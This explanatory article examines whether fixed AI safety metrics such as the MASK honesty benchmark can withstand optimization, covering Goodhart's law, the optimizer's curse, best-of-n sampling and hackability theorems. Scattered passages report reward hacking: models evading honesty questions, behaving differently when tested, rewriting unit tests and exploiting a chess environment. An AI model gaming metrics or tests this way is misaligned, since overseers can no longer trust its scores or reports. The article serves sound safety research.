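# Whether any fixed safety metric can survive optimization by more capable AI systems

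## What it means for a safety metric to survive optimization

A safety metric is a measurement that stands in for a property of an AI system that people want but cannot observe directly, such as honesty or the absence of hidden aims. Developers use safety metrics to train models, choose between training methods and judge whether a model is fit for release. All of these uses favour higher scores, but a score can rise without any improvement in the property it stands for. Researchers disagree about how far this problem goes, and in particular about whether a metric fixed in advance can stay informative once a highly capable system is searching for ways to score well on it.

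### The goal and the metric

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) introduces a test of whether language models say what they believe. Each item concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model answers several neutral prompts about the fact, and the answer it gives consistently counts as its belief. A separate "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement. A second language model extracts the claim from each answer, a program compares the claims, and a conflict counts as a lie. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies.

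The goal here is honesty, and the metric is the score. The test's design shows how they differ. The test covers false statements but not misleading silence. Its scoring rule doesn't count dodging a question as lying, so a model that dodged every question would score perfectly. The automated pipeline also makes mistakes. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, its labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

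MASK is still an improvement on earlier tests. Developers had treated many of those as honesty tests, but they measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are true. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while the honesty score fell (−0.60). A developer who mistook accuracy for honesty would have concluded that models were becoming more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which uses a similar honesty score, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86.46% for accuracy and 68.99% for honesty.

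A metric is valid to the extent that differences in the metric track differences in the goal, across the behaviour the system actually reaches. The last condition matters most. The 86.4% agreement was measured on models that nobody had trained to do well on MASK, because MASK was new, so it is weak evidence about models that have been trained to do well on it.

### Goodhart's law

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, on British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it as a means of control. In the best-known version, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, a measure that has become a target "ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives both versions. Goodhart described a tendency,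 while Strathern's wording sounds like a rule without exceptions. Neither version specifies how much pressure makes a measure fail or how bad the result is.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: whoever picks the highest scores also picks the cases where the metric errs upward.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the relation between metric and goal that people observed in ordinary conditions no longer holds.
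- Causal: an intervention raises the metric without passing through whatever tied it to the goal, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.
- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, acts on the knowledge that the metric is in use.

The regressional mechanism is the mildest of the four. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It calls this mechanism the easiest to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores in advance. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid the regressional effect. In their simplest model, however, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, and higher scores still go with higher values of the goal.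 The score overstates how good the selected cases are, but selecting by it still helps. A metric can therefore diverge somewhat from the goal and remain useful, so "survive" needs a more exact meaning.

### Fixed metrics, capability and pressure

A metric is fixed if its definition and data do not change in response to the optimizer. The optimizer is whatever raises the metric: a training process, a selection among candidates, or an AI agent that acts or does research. MASK is a fixed metric if its scoring rule and 1,000 public examples are frozen. If its designers began to count evasion as failure after models learned to evade, they would be revising the metric. Ren and colleagues also keep 500 examples private to detect models that have overfitted to the public ones, but evasion would earn full marks on the private examples too, because the scoring rule is the same.

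"More capable" refers to what the optimizer can find and do, while optimization pressure is how far it has moved behaviour from its starting point in search of a higher score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models optimizing against a learned scorer. It varied the pressure over a wide range, but it cautions that the results do not cover adversarial manipulation of the scorer, since the models were too weak to attempt it. A stronger model might behave differently at the same pressure.

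The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual measure of how far this moves behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over outputs x drawn from the new distribution q, where p is the old distribution. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are the same.

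Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a model with just two possible outputs, each with probability one half, of which one scores higher. With n = 2, the low-scoring output survives only if both draws produce it, so the high-scoring one appears with probability 3/4. The divergence is then ¾ ln 1.5 + ¼ ln 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. With n = 4 the probability is 15/16 and the divergence about 0.46. However large n becomes, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, because the only thing left to do is to produce the high-scoring output every time. (The formula that many papers give for best-of-n, ln n − (n−1)/n, is in general an upper bound.)

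Best-of-n sampling can only increase the frequency of outputs the model already produces, so the underlying model's capability limits which exploits the procedure can reach. KL divergence measures how far behaviour has moved but not whether it moved towards the goal, so the divergence is the same whether the high-scoring output is an honest answer or an evasive one.

### Three grades of survival

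Suppose a developer trains a model to raise its MASK score, and people want a model that says what it believes when asked. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Lies | Evades | States its belief | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| After some training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| After more training | 0% | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The strictest standard is faithful ranking, which requires that the metric never rank worse behaviour above better. The metric in the table fails this standard because the last model scores higher than the one before it but is worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a metric "unhackable" with respect to a goal if the two never rank a pair of behaviours in opposite orders, though one may rank them equally when the other does not. Its example is a cleaning robot in a house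 with three rooms of equal value. A metric that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A metric that gives everything the same score is also unhackable, but useless.

Continued gain is a weaker standard that requires the goal to keep rising, on average, as the metric rises. The invented model meets it up to the second row and then passes a turning point, the amount of pressure beyond which the metric still rises but the goal falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two ways of losing continued gain. They examine how the correlation between goal and metric among the top-scoring cases changes as that group shrinks. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation falls to zero, so that further optimization is useless, and a strong one if it turns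 negative, so that further optimization does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds the term "benign" for the case where optimization stays useful. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, which of these occurs depends on how often the metric makes very large errors.

The most lenient standard, no net loss, requires only that the goal not end below its starting point. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this standard to define reward hacking. A metric counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the goal over the behaviour of some ordinary "base policy", and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the goal lower than it was under that policy. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, the metric is average speed, and the goal is a short total commute. Cars that optimized average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so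 highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The score on the goal fell to −57.4 thousand, compared with −2.3 thousand for human-like driving.

The invented model also fails this standard, because its share of plain answers fell from 40% to 20%. If it had ended with half plain answers and half evasions, its score would still be 100%, and it would have failed the continued gain standard but met the no net loss standard. The right standard depends on how the metric is used. A regulator who compares rival models by score needs something close to faithful ranking, at least among the models being compared, whereas no net loss is enough for a developer who only wants training to leave the model better than it was.

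### Three ways of optimizing a metric

The most direct way to optimize a metric is to train on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, developers train a scorer to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this method and two related ones, one that replaces the human judgements with those of another AI model and one that replaces them with programmed checks such as unit tests. In all three, training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the scoring.

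Developers also select by a metric without training on it. They use it to choose among outputs, as in best-of-n, or among methods. Ren and colleagues tried an instruction to be honest and an adjustment to a model's internal representations. On the smaller of two Llama 2 models, the instruction improved the MASK score more (12.2% against 6.6%), but on the larger one the adjustment improved it more (13.1% against 8.8%), so a developer choosing by score would use a different method for each model.

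The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that using a detector to validate models differs in kind from training against it. Validation is like asking strangers to translate a French phrase and choosing the first who succeeds, which finds a French speaker. Training is like putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for saying a given sentence in French, which gets whoever passes by first, since anyone can look the sentence up. The post concedes that validation may still achieve little. If 1% of candidate models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some metrics do more good in training and others when held out for validation, and that what developers leave out of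 training determines what they can still measure.

The remaining way is for an agent that knows or guesses the metric to act so as to score well, which requires no training or selection on the metric. A model that recognized MASK's pressure prompts as a test could answer them honestly and lie elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe models that treat the evaluator as an object to manipulate, and coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. *calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post on models that behave differently under test, points out that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends on whether the evaluation catches 99% or 60% of the faults it looks for. Capability matters most directly here, since the agent has to work out what the metric is and how to satisfy it.

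### The order of the quantifiers

"No metric survives optimization" can mean several things, depending on whether the metric or the optimizer comes first. Consider these claims:

- Every metric fails against some optimizer.
- Some metric holds against every optimizer.
- For each optimizer, some metric holds.

If every metric fails against some optimizer, then no metric holds against every optimizer, but for each optimizer there may still be some metric that holds. For example, if two honesty benchmarks have different questions, and two models have each memorized the answers to a different benchmark, then each benchmark fails against the model that memorized it but still works on the other. To refute the claim that for each optimizer some metric holds, a sceptic would have to show that a single optimizer defeats every metric, as a model that had memorized both benchmarks would in this example.

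A fixed metric is chosen first, and the optimizer then responds to it. If developers might face any optimizer, a proof that every metric fails against at least one would therefore show that no fixed metric can be relied on to survive. It would leave open whether developers who know which optimizer they face can choose a metric that works. Whether a metric can survive also depends on which policies the agent can adopt. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can adopt any policy, including randomized ones, no metric is unhackable except in trivial cases. They also prove that for any finite set of policies, at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of metric and goal exists, though the pair can differ between sets.

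The first of four positions is that a strong enough optimizer will find the gap between any fixed metric and its goal. The best-known form of this argument is called Goodhart's Curse. The second is that such optimizers are possible, but a metric stays reliable if developers limit how hard anything optimizes it. Under the third, developers give up on fixed metrics and instead revise the metric as exploits appear, or hide it from the optimizer. The fourth is that some metrics have no such gap because they rest on an exact check, such as a machine-checked proof, that passes only if the stated property holds.

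## The argument that a strong enough optimizer finds the gap

The best-known case against fixed metrics comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician and co-author of the four-way classification of Goodhart effects. They make it in short essays and encyclopedia entries, not as a proof. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

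1. A finite metric differs from the goal somewhere.
2. A search for high scores favours the places where the metric errs upward.
3. A more capable optimizer searches more places.
4. So at the highest scores that a sufficiently capable optimizer reaches, the metric no longer tracks the goal.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that training needs an explicit mathematical objective, while people's preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unstated, so the objective will omit something. The second is that even with a perfect objective, developers could only estimate it from a finite sample of situations. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that has learned to associate insects with foliage and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. A benchmark is also a finite sample, so models that give the same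 answers to MASK's 1,000 public examples could behave in many different ways elsewhere.

### From the optimizer's curse to Goodhart's Curse

Support for premise 2 comes from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their simplest case. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because picking the highest favours estimates that err upward.

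The effect is worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, the Arbital encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's version of the argument, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that typically err by $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that typically err by $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad ones about nine times in ten.

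Yudkowsky calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's Curse." The optimizer's curse concerns errors in estimating what given options are worth, while Goodhart's law concerns measures that lose their meaning once people aim at them, as lines of code did when IBM paid programmers by the line. Yudkowsky joins the two by treating a flaw in a metric's definition as another kind of upward error. Let V be what people value and U the measure that an AI maximizes. Even if the AI has no hostile intent, its search for very high U will tend to end where U − V is large, because U is unusually likely to be high there.

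Under premise 3, the problem grows with capability. According to Arbital, a more powerful AI implicitly searches a larger space of options, so it finds smaller loopholes and magnifies smaller flaws. The search doesn't have to list the options one by one, since training that raises a score step by step also follows any errors that inflate the score.

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting for the optimizer's curse by starting from a prior expectation of how good the options are and trusting very high estimates less. Yudkowsky replies that the prior can also contain flaws, and that a wide enough search will find them. He responds similarly to the proposal that an AI should treat U as only an estimate of V and act cautiously where it is unsure. The AI would need a formal description, T, of what it is estimating, and any difference between T and V would remain.

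In the entry's example, developers define human values by reference to human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it learns something about T when people shout "stop". A more advanced AI scans a brain, becomes certain about T, and concludes that giving people heroin maximizes it. It now learns nothing new from the shouting. The AI's caution protected people only while the AI was uncertain about T, and it would have passed tests run during that period.

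### An exploit with a probability of one in a million

Best-of-n sampling makes the argument quantitative. Suppose one in a million of a model's samples is an exploit that outscores every real solution. Best-of-n then returns an exploit whenever the n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Number of draws | Chance that the exploit wins | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|
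| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 12.8 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 15.1 nats |

Suppose also that the metric ranks all the real solutions correctly. A developer who runs best-of-1,000 a hundred times then has about a 90% chance of never seeing the exploit, and will find that more draws give better outputs. Those results give no sign that further draws will eventually make the outputs worse. At a million draws, most selections return the exploit, although the ceiling on the divergence is only slightly more than double its value at 1,000 draws.

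Greater capability can have the same effect without extra samples because it can make the exploit more common. If a stronger model can predict what the metric rewards well enough to produce the exploit once in a thousand samples, best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time, whereas the weaker model was almost always safe with the same number of samples.

Garrabrant argues in *Optimization Amplifies* that strong search requires an unusually precise target. For example, a search might pick, from a set of random numbers between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the one it picks is about equally likely to be near 0 or near 1. With an enormous set, it is almost certainly near 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 hardly affects the search over ten numbers, but it moves the result of the larger search from near 1 to near 0.

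### Garrabrant's three kinds of robustness

If small tests cannot reveal a rare exploit, developers need another way to judge a metric. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, proposes judging AI designs by how they respond to changes in capability, and distinguishes three kinds of robustness:

- Robustness to scaling up: the design does not depend on the AI being too weak to do something.
- Robustness to scaling down: the design does not depend on the AI being strong enough, or at least fails gracefully if it isn't. A system that acts on its predictions of what people would approve of may go badly wrong if the predictions are poor.
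- Robustness to relative scale: the design does not depend on its parts being about equally strong. If one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them, a much stronger suggester may find plans that take advantage of the checker's weaknesses.

An honesty benchmark is not robust to scaling up if it works only because models cannot recognize it as a test. A monitor that works only while it is about as capable as the model it watches is not robust to relative scale.

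To check a design for robustness to scaling up, Garrabrant suggests asking what would happen if the AI actually maximized the thing it is optimizing for. He thinks this matters in practice because he suspects that AI is still early on its growth curve, so large differences in capability could arrive quickly, and he expects people to build the scaled-up versions. A developer can also ask the question without knowing how rare an exploit is. Garrabrant grants that developers may still have to rely on designs that fail this check and take care not to push them too far.

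### Whether the optimizer can reach the gap

The existence of a gap does not show that any optimizer will find it. If the exploit in the example had a probability of one in 10³⁰, a developer would need about 10³⁰ draws to find it, and if it had a probability of zero, no number of draws would be enough. Under premise 3, stronger optimizers search more places, but not necessarily all of them. Premise 2 also requires that something is searching for high scores, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner says that some kinds of agent do not.

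Yudkowsky answers that developers should not make safety depend on guesses about what an AI will be able to do. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016) asks whether an AI would still behave acceptably, or fail safely, if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If it would not, developers should treat that as a bug, even if the situation seems remote. The entry compares this with a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the program even if no such alignment were due for a century. An AI that searches for a way around a safety measure is likewise badly designed, even if its developers expect the search to find nothing.

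This is a standard for engineers to meet, not evidence about what optimizers can reach. In a comment on the entry, Paul, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, objects to applying it to differences in strength between the parts of a system. He does not expect one part to become vastly more capable than the others without anyone noticing. He also thinks developers can say fairly precisely how large a difference is safe, so whether to design for larger ones depends on how likely they are. The reply is that the AI should detect such a difference and shut itself down.

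The disagreement matters less for a metric than for a whole AI system. A system that fails the test can be redesigned to stop and wait for approval, as the entry recommends, but a benchmark cannot, because it only assigns scores. The test assumes an optimizer with unlimited power, so any fixed benchmark with a gap would fail it. A developer therefore cannot use the test to determine which of two flawed benchmarks will hold up better against existing models.

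### Whether exploits outscore real solutions

The million-draw example assumed that the exploit scores higher than every real solution, and most of the result depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that the metric has a ceiling, as MASK's score does at 100%. Suppose also that one sample in a thousand is a real solution that reaches the ceiling, and one in a million is an exploit that does. If the developer breaks ties at random, they will select an exploit at most about 0.1% of the time, however many samples they draw, because real solutions with full marks turn up a thousand times as often.

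Yudkowsky acknowledges this weakness in his entry, writing that the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". He also reports a counterexample from Garrabrant, in which a positively correlated goal and metric jointly follow a normal distribution and choosing the highest score is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. The counterexample is much like the simplest model in Garrabrant's paper with Manheim.

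The entry lists conditions that would protect a search over many options, including very precise estimates, errors that mostly affect all options alike, and real solutions whose advantage is bigger than the uncertainty. The last condition is consistent with Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which fixed an error in their simulations and confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. A metric should therefore hold up better when good behaviour is far superior to the alternatives than when all the options are nearly equal.

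Yudkowsky suggests when the curse does apply with the example of an AI that maximizes smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than there are now, but filling space with tiny molecular smiley faces would produce vastly more, perhaps 10³⁰ times as many. The happiest outcome therefore scores well on the metric but far below the maximum, and the outcome with the most smiles contains almost no happiness. Because a count of smiles has no ceiling, exploits can outscore real solutions by an enormous margin. A benchmark capped at 100% prevents such a margin, though it can still reward an exploit that is more common than honest success.

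A reader commenting below the entry suggests another condition, that Goodhart's Curse arises when a learned scorer judges inputs that an AI can alter in a great many ways. The reader compares this to image classifiers, which researchers can often fool by slightly adjusting many of the values in a picture. Garrabrant's two-variable example lacks that freedom, which would explain why nothing goes wrong in it.

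Optimizers are also prone to use exploits when they can't find a real solution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites an experiment in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that they could not win legally. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but added "task impossible, peers doing it". Both cases support premise 2 for tasks that are too hard for the optimizer, but they provide little evidence about tasks on which honest work can earn full marks.

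### Whether a higher score does harm

Even an exploit that scores highest on the metric need not leave people worse off. In Garrabrant's example with the random numbers, suppose the goal is to be far from 0.501 and the metric rewards distance from 0.499. Strong search picks a number near 1, although the best choice was 0. That number is about 0.499 away from 0.501, while 0 is 0.501 away, so the loss is less than half a percent.

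*Photons = Tokens* (2026) claims that optimization will distort any metric of beneficial AI behaviour, however carefully people construct it, and that better engineering cannot solve this while the quality of measurement stays the same. This distortion need not harm the goal, though the two are easily confused. In the paper's own model, a fixed fraction of every gain in the score is a real gain in the goal. If the fraction is 80%, a 10-point rise in the score brings 8 points of real improvement, and a 100-point rise brings 80. The score overstates the improvement by 2 points in the first case and 20 in the second, but the goal keeps rising, so the model meets the standard of continued gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly distinguishes distortion from harm. It warns that a correlation seen in ordinary conditions does not show that maximizing a metric maximizes the goal,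 but adds that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce the goal either.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* accepts that optimization can stay useful in some conditions. But it argues that nobody can check in advance whether those conditions hold, because that would require a mathematical description of the goal, which developers lack. It calls the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, since a system with many kinds of behaviour can go wrong in many ways that its objective doesn't rule out. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that harm will follow. The paper recommends stopping optimization early or limiting what a model can represent, and so concedes that a flawed metric can be safe to use up to some point.

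Großmann's paper makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It argues that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, partly because training optimizes imperfect metrics and partly because verifying complex systems runs into computational limits. It grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Some metrics could hold up well even without a general guarantee, so the paper does not establish premise 4 for every metric.

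Großmann adds a reason to worry about rare failures even when most behaviour is good. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times in ten million, and the damage may spread if AI systems copy themselves or if competition rewards the faulty behaviour. This differs from the best-of-n example, where search replaces a good answer with the exploit. Here the other 9,999,990 uses may go well, and the concern is how much harm the ten failures can do. A safety metric could rank every system correctly and still not solve this problem, because the best system available might fail once in a million uses.

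## What the impossibility theorems prove

Two theorems support the case against fixed metrics. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no metric ranks all behaviour faithfully. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an agent neglects whatever its evaluation leaves out. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites both, along with some experiments, as showing that the gap between a metric and true quality "widens with pressure", though neither theorem states this.

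### When a metric never reverses a ranking

Skalse and colleagues use the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected total reward from following it, with later rewards discounted. The goal and the metric are both reward functions, so each ranks all the policies by value. The pair is hackable if some policy has a higher value than another under the metric but a lower value under the goal.

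A metric is unhackable if it is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score, or equivalent to the goal, meaning it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal. The main theorem is that, for any goal that isn't itself trivial, no other metric is unhackable if the available policies include an open set, roughly a region where the agent can adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction.

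The proof is simplest for an agent that can choose a policy at random and then stick to it. Suppose the goal and the metric never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both, and the agent can reach any value in between by mixing these two. Now take a third policy. One mixture matches its value on the goal, and one matches its value on the metric. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the third policy on one measure and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two mixtures are therefore the same for every policy, so the goal and the metric put all policies in the same order. For agents that cannot remember an earlier random choice, the proof instead uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is a linear function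 of these counts.

The problem remains even among good policies, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best also include an open set. The same is true of nearly deterministic policies. According to Skalse's Alignment Forum summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, it is also true of policies close to a given starting policy. Keeping a model close to its starting point therefore cannot guarantee faithful ranking, though it may be enough for a weaker standard.

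### Finite sets of policies

The second theorem is more encouraging. It originally stated that for any goal and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable metric that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line.

For example, suppose a robot's policies differ only in how often it cleans a single room. Any reward function must score more cleaning higher, score it lower, or score all the policies the same. A metric must therefore rank the policies in the same order as the goal, rank them in reverse order, or score them all the same.

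The proof works by gradually changing the goal's reward function into its opposite. Some policies must tie before any ranking reverses, and the reward function at the first tie is the metric the theorem guarantees. The added condition ensures that the change can avoid making all the policies tie at once.

In a summary, Skalse calls this result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice" because the metric is essentially a slightly altered copy of the goal. A developer would have to already know the goal to construct the metric. Training also adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so it doesn't choose from a short list of policies. A developer comparing five finished models does have a finite set, but the theorem only shows that a suitable metric exists, not that the developer's benchmark is such a metric.

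### A reversed ranking that does no lasting harm

Three invented policies show how little it takes to make a metric hackable.

| Policy | True value | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| 60% A, 40% C | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The metric gives A and B the same score, but it doesn't reverse any ranking among the three. If the agent can also mix A and C, the mixture in the last row scores higher than B but is worse, so the metric is hackable. If the agent could mix only A and B, no ranking would reverse, because all those mixtures score zero and none is better than C.

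The best policy, C, still gets the metric's highest score. An optimizer that starts at B and raises the score might pass through mixtures worse than B, but only while the score is below 0.5. At a score of c, the lowest possible true value is 1 + 2c, which is above 2 once c is above 0.5. The metric therefore fails faithful ranking and may temporarily fail continued gain, but an optimizer that reaches the maximum score never ends with a net loss.

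Best-of-n sampling wouldn't cause even a temporary loss here. If A, B and C are equally likely outputs of a model, their average true value is 2. Best-of-2 returns C five times in nine and A and B two times in nine each, which raises the average to 2.33. Increasing n brings the average closer to 3.

Even when a metric is hackable, an optimizer may never make a change that works against the goal. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts mostly harmless cases in which very good behaviour scores badly. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change and then give it up for a higher score. They are more concerned about simple good behaviours that score badly, because training may find these early and abandon them after developers have come to trust the metric.

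A developer who only wants to avoid a net loss can consider far fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse's definition of unhackability to just two, the starting policy and the one that maximizes the metric. If the metric ranks the second above the first, and the metric and the goal are unhackable on this set, then the second policy meets the goal at least as well as the first.

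*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of error in specifying the goal, however small, there is a metric with that much error whose optimization would be catastrophic. The paper adds that not all metrics with that much error are catastrophic, and that the one built for the proof is "not particularly natural". A developer who knows only the size of the error therefore cannot rule out catastrophe, but may still have a safe metric.

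Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". That conclusion follows only if safety requires faithful ranking. They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that, up to 2022, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They recommend treating a learned reward as a way to produce a policy under controlled conditions, then validating that policy before release.

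### Errors in a simulated world

A metric can also mislead when its scoring is correct but it is computed in an inaccurate simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to such simulations, called world models, which predict what happens after each action. It calls a world model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality.

Skalse's proof does not carry over directly, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of what happens next. The new proof compares the direction of policy change that raises true value fastest with the one that raises simulated value fastest. If the two directions differ at some policy, a small change there can raise one value while lowering the other. If they are the same everywhere, the simulation and reality rank all policies the same way. A simulation is therefore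 exploitable on any set of policies that includes an open set, unless it is equivalent to reality or one of the two is trivial. The proof also covers errors in the rewards, so Skalse's first theorem is a special case.

The theorem on finite sets has no such counterpart for simulations. The paper's counterexample has one policy that earns a reward at every step, one that never does, and one in between. Every simulation ranks them correctly, so there is no unexploitable simulation whose ranking differs from reality. The guarantee's failure is harmless here because exploitation is impossible.

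The paper also proves a limit on how large a reversal can be. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the simulation's probability for any next event is wrong by at most one percentage point. If discounting gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, a policy can earn at most 10, and it cannot beat another policy by more than 0.83 in simulation while losing to it by more than 0.83 in reality. With an effective horizon of 100 steps and the same error, this limit rises to 49.7, about half the maximum reward of 100. These are worst-case limits, but they suggest that a simulated safety test could rank behaviour well on short tasks and badly on long ones.

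### What an agent neglects

Wang and Huang start from economics. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers rewarded for measurable tasks shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already compared AI reward functions to contracts that leave things out. Wang and Huang build a version of Holmström and Milgrom's model for AI agents on five axioms:

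- The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort.
- Each tool the agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and so do some pairs of tools.

The last axiom matters only for their second result. They also assume that effort on a dimension improves it with diminishing returns, and that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the dimensions. Let wᵢ be how much people value dimension i, and rᵢ its weight in the metric. The agent gives dimension i an effective weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the metric covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the goal, drives the agent's behaviour.

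Under Proposition 1, the agent puts no more than the ideal effort into any unmeasured dimension, its overall division of effort differs from the ideal, and the quality of its work is lower than it would be under the ideal division. The proof compares each effective weight with the true weight. The ratio is 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension and always higher for a measured one. Since the budget is fixed, effort moves away from the unmeasured dimensions. Wang and Huang describe the first part as an instance of Holmström and Milgrom's result. They say their own contribution is to show that developers can calculate these ratios, because they can inspect a reward model more easily than an employer can inspect how a worker responds to pay.

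Suppose quality has two dimensions, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and people give each a weight of 1. The metric gives the first a weight of 2 and ignores the second. With λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Because of the square roots, the agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, which is 9 to 1. One unit of effort then produces a true quality of √0.9 + √0.1, or about 1.26, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

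Wang and Huang's proposition is slightly too broad as stated. They say the first bit of effort on every dimension need not be extremely productive, but without that condition the agent may do exactly what people want. Suppose quality is ln(1 + effort), the true weights are 10 and 1, and the metric gives the first dimension a weight of 10. An agent with one unit of effort puts all of it into the first dimension, which is also the best allocation under the true weights.

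### Whether one score can cover everything

A single score can reflect every dimension of an agent's work. Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator that judges the whole of the work still captures only one dimension if it outputs a single score, however complex its internal workings are. But their own measure of true quality is a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. In the example above, a metric that scored the plain sum of the two dimensions would lead the agent to split its effort evenly and reach the ideal. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues more generally that one score can perfectly represent the ordering a task needs, so compressing quality into one score does not by itself prove that hacking must occur.

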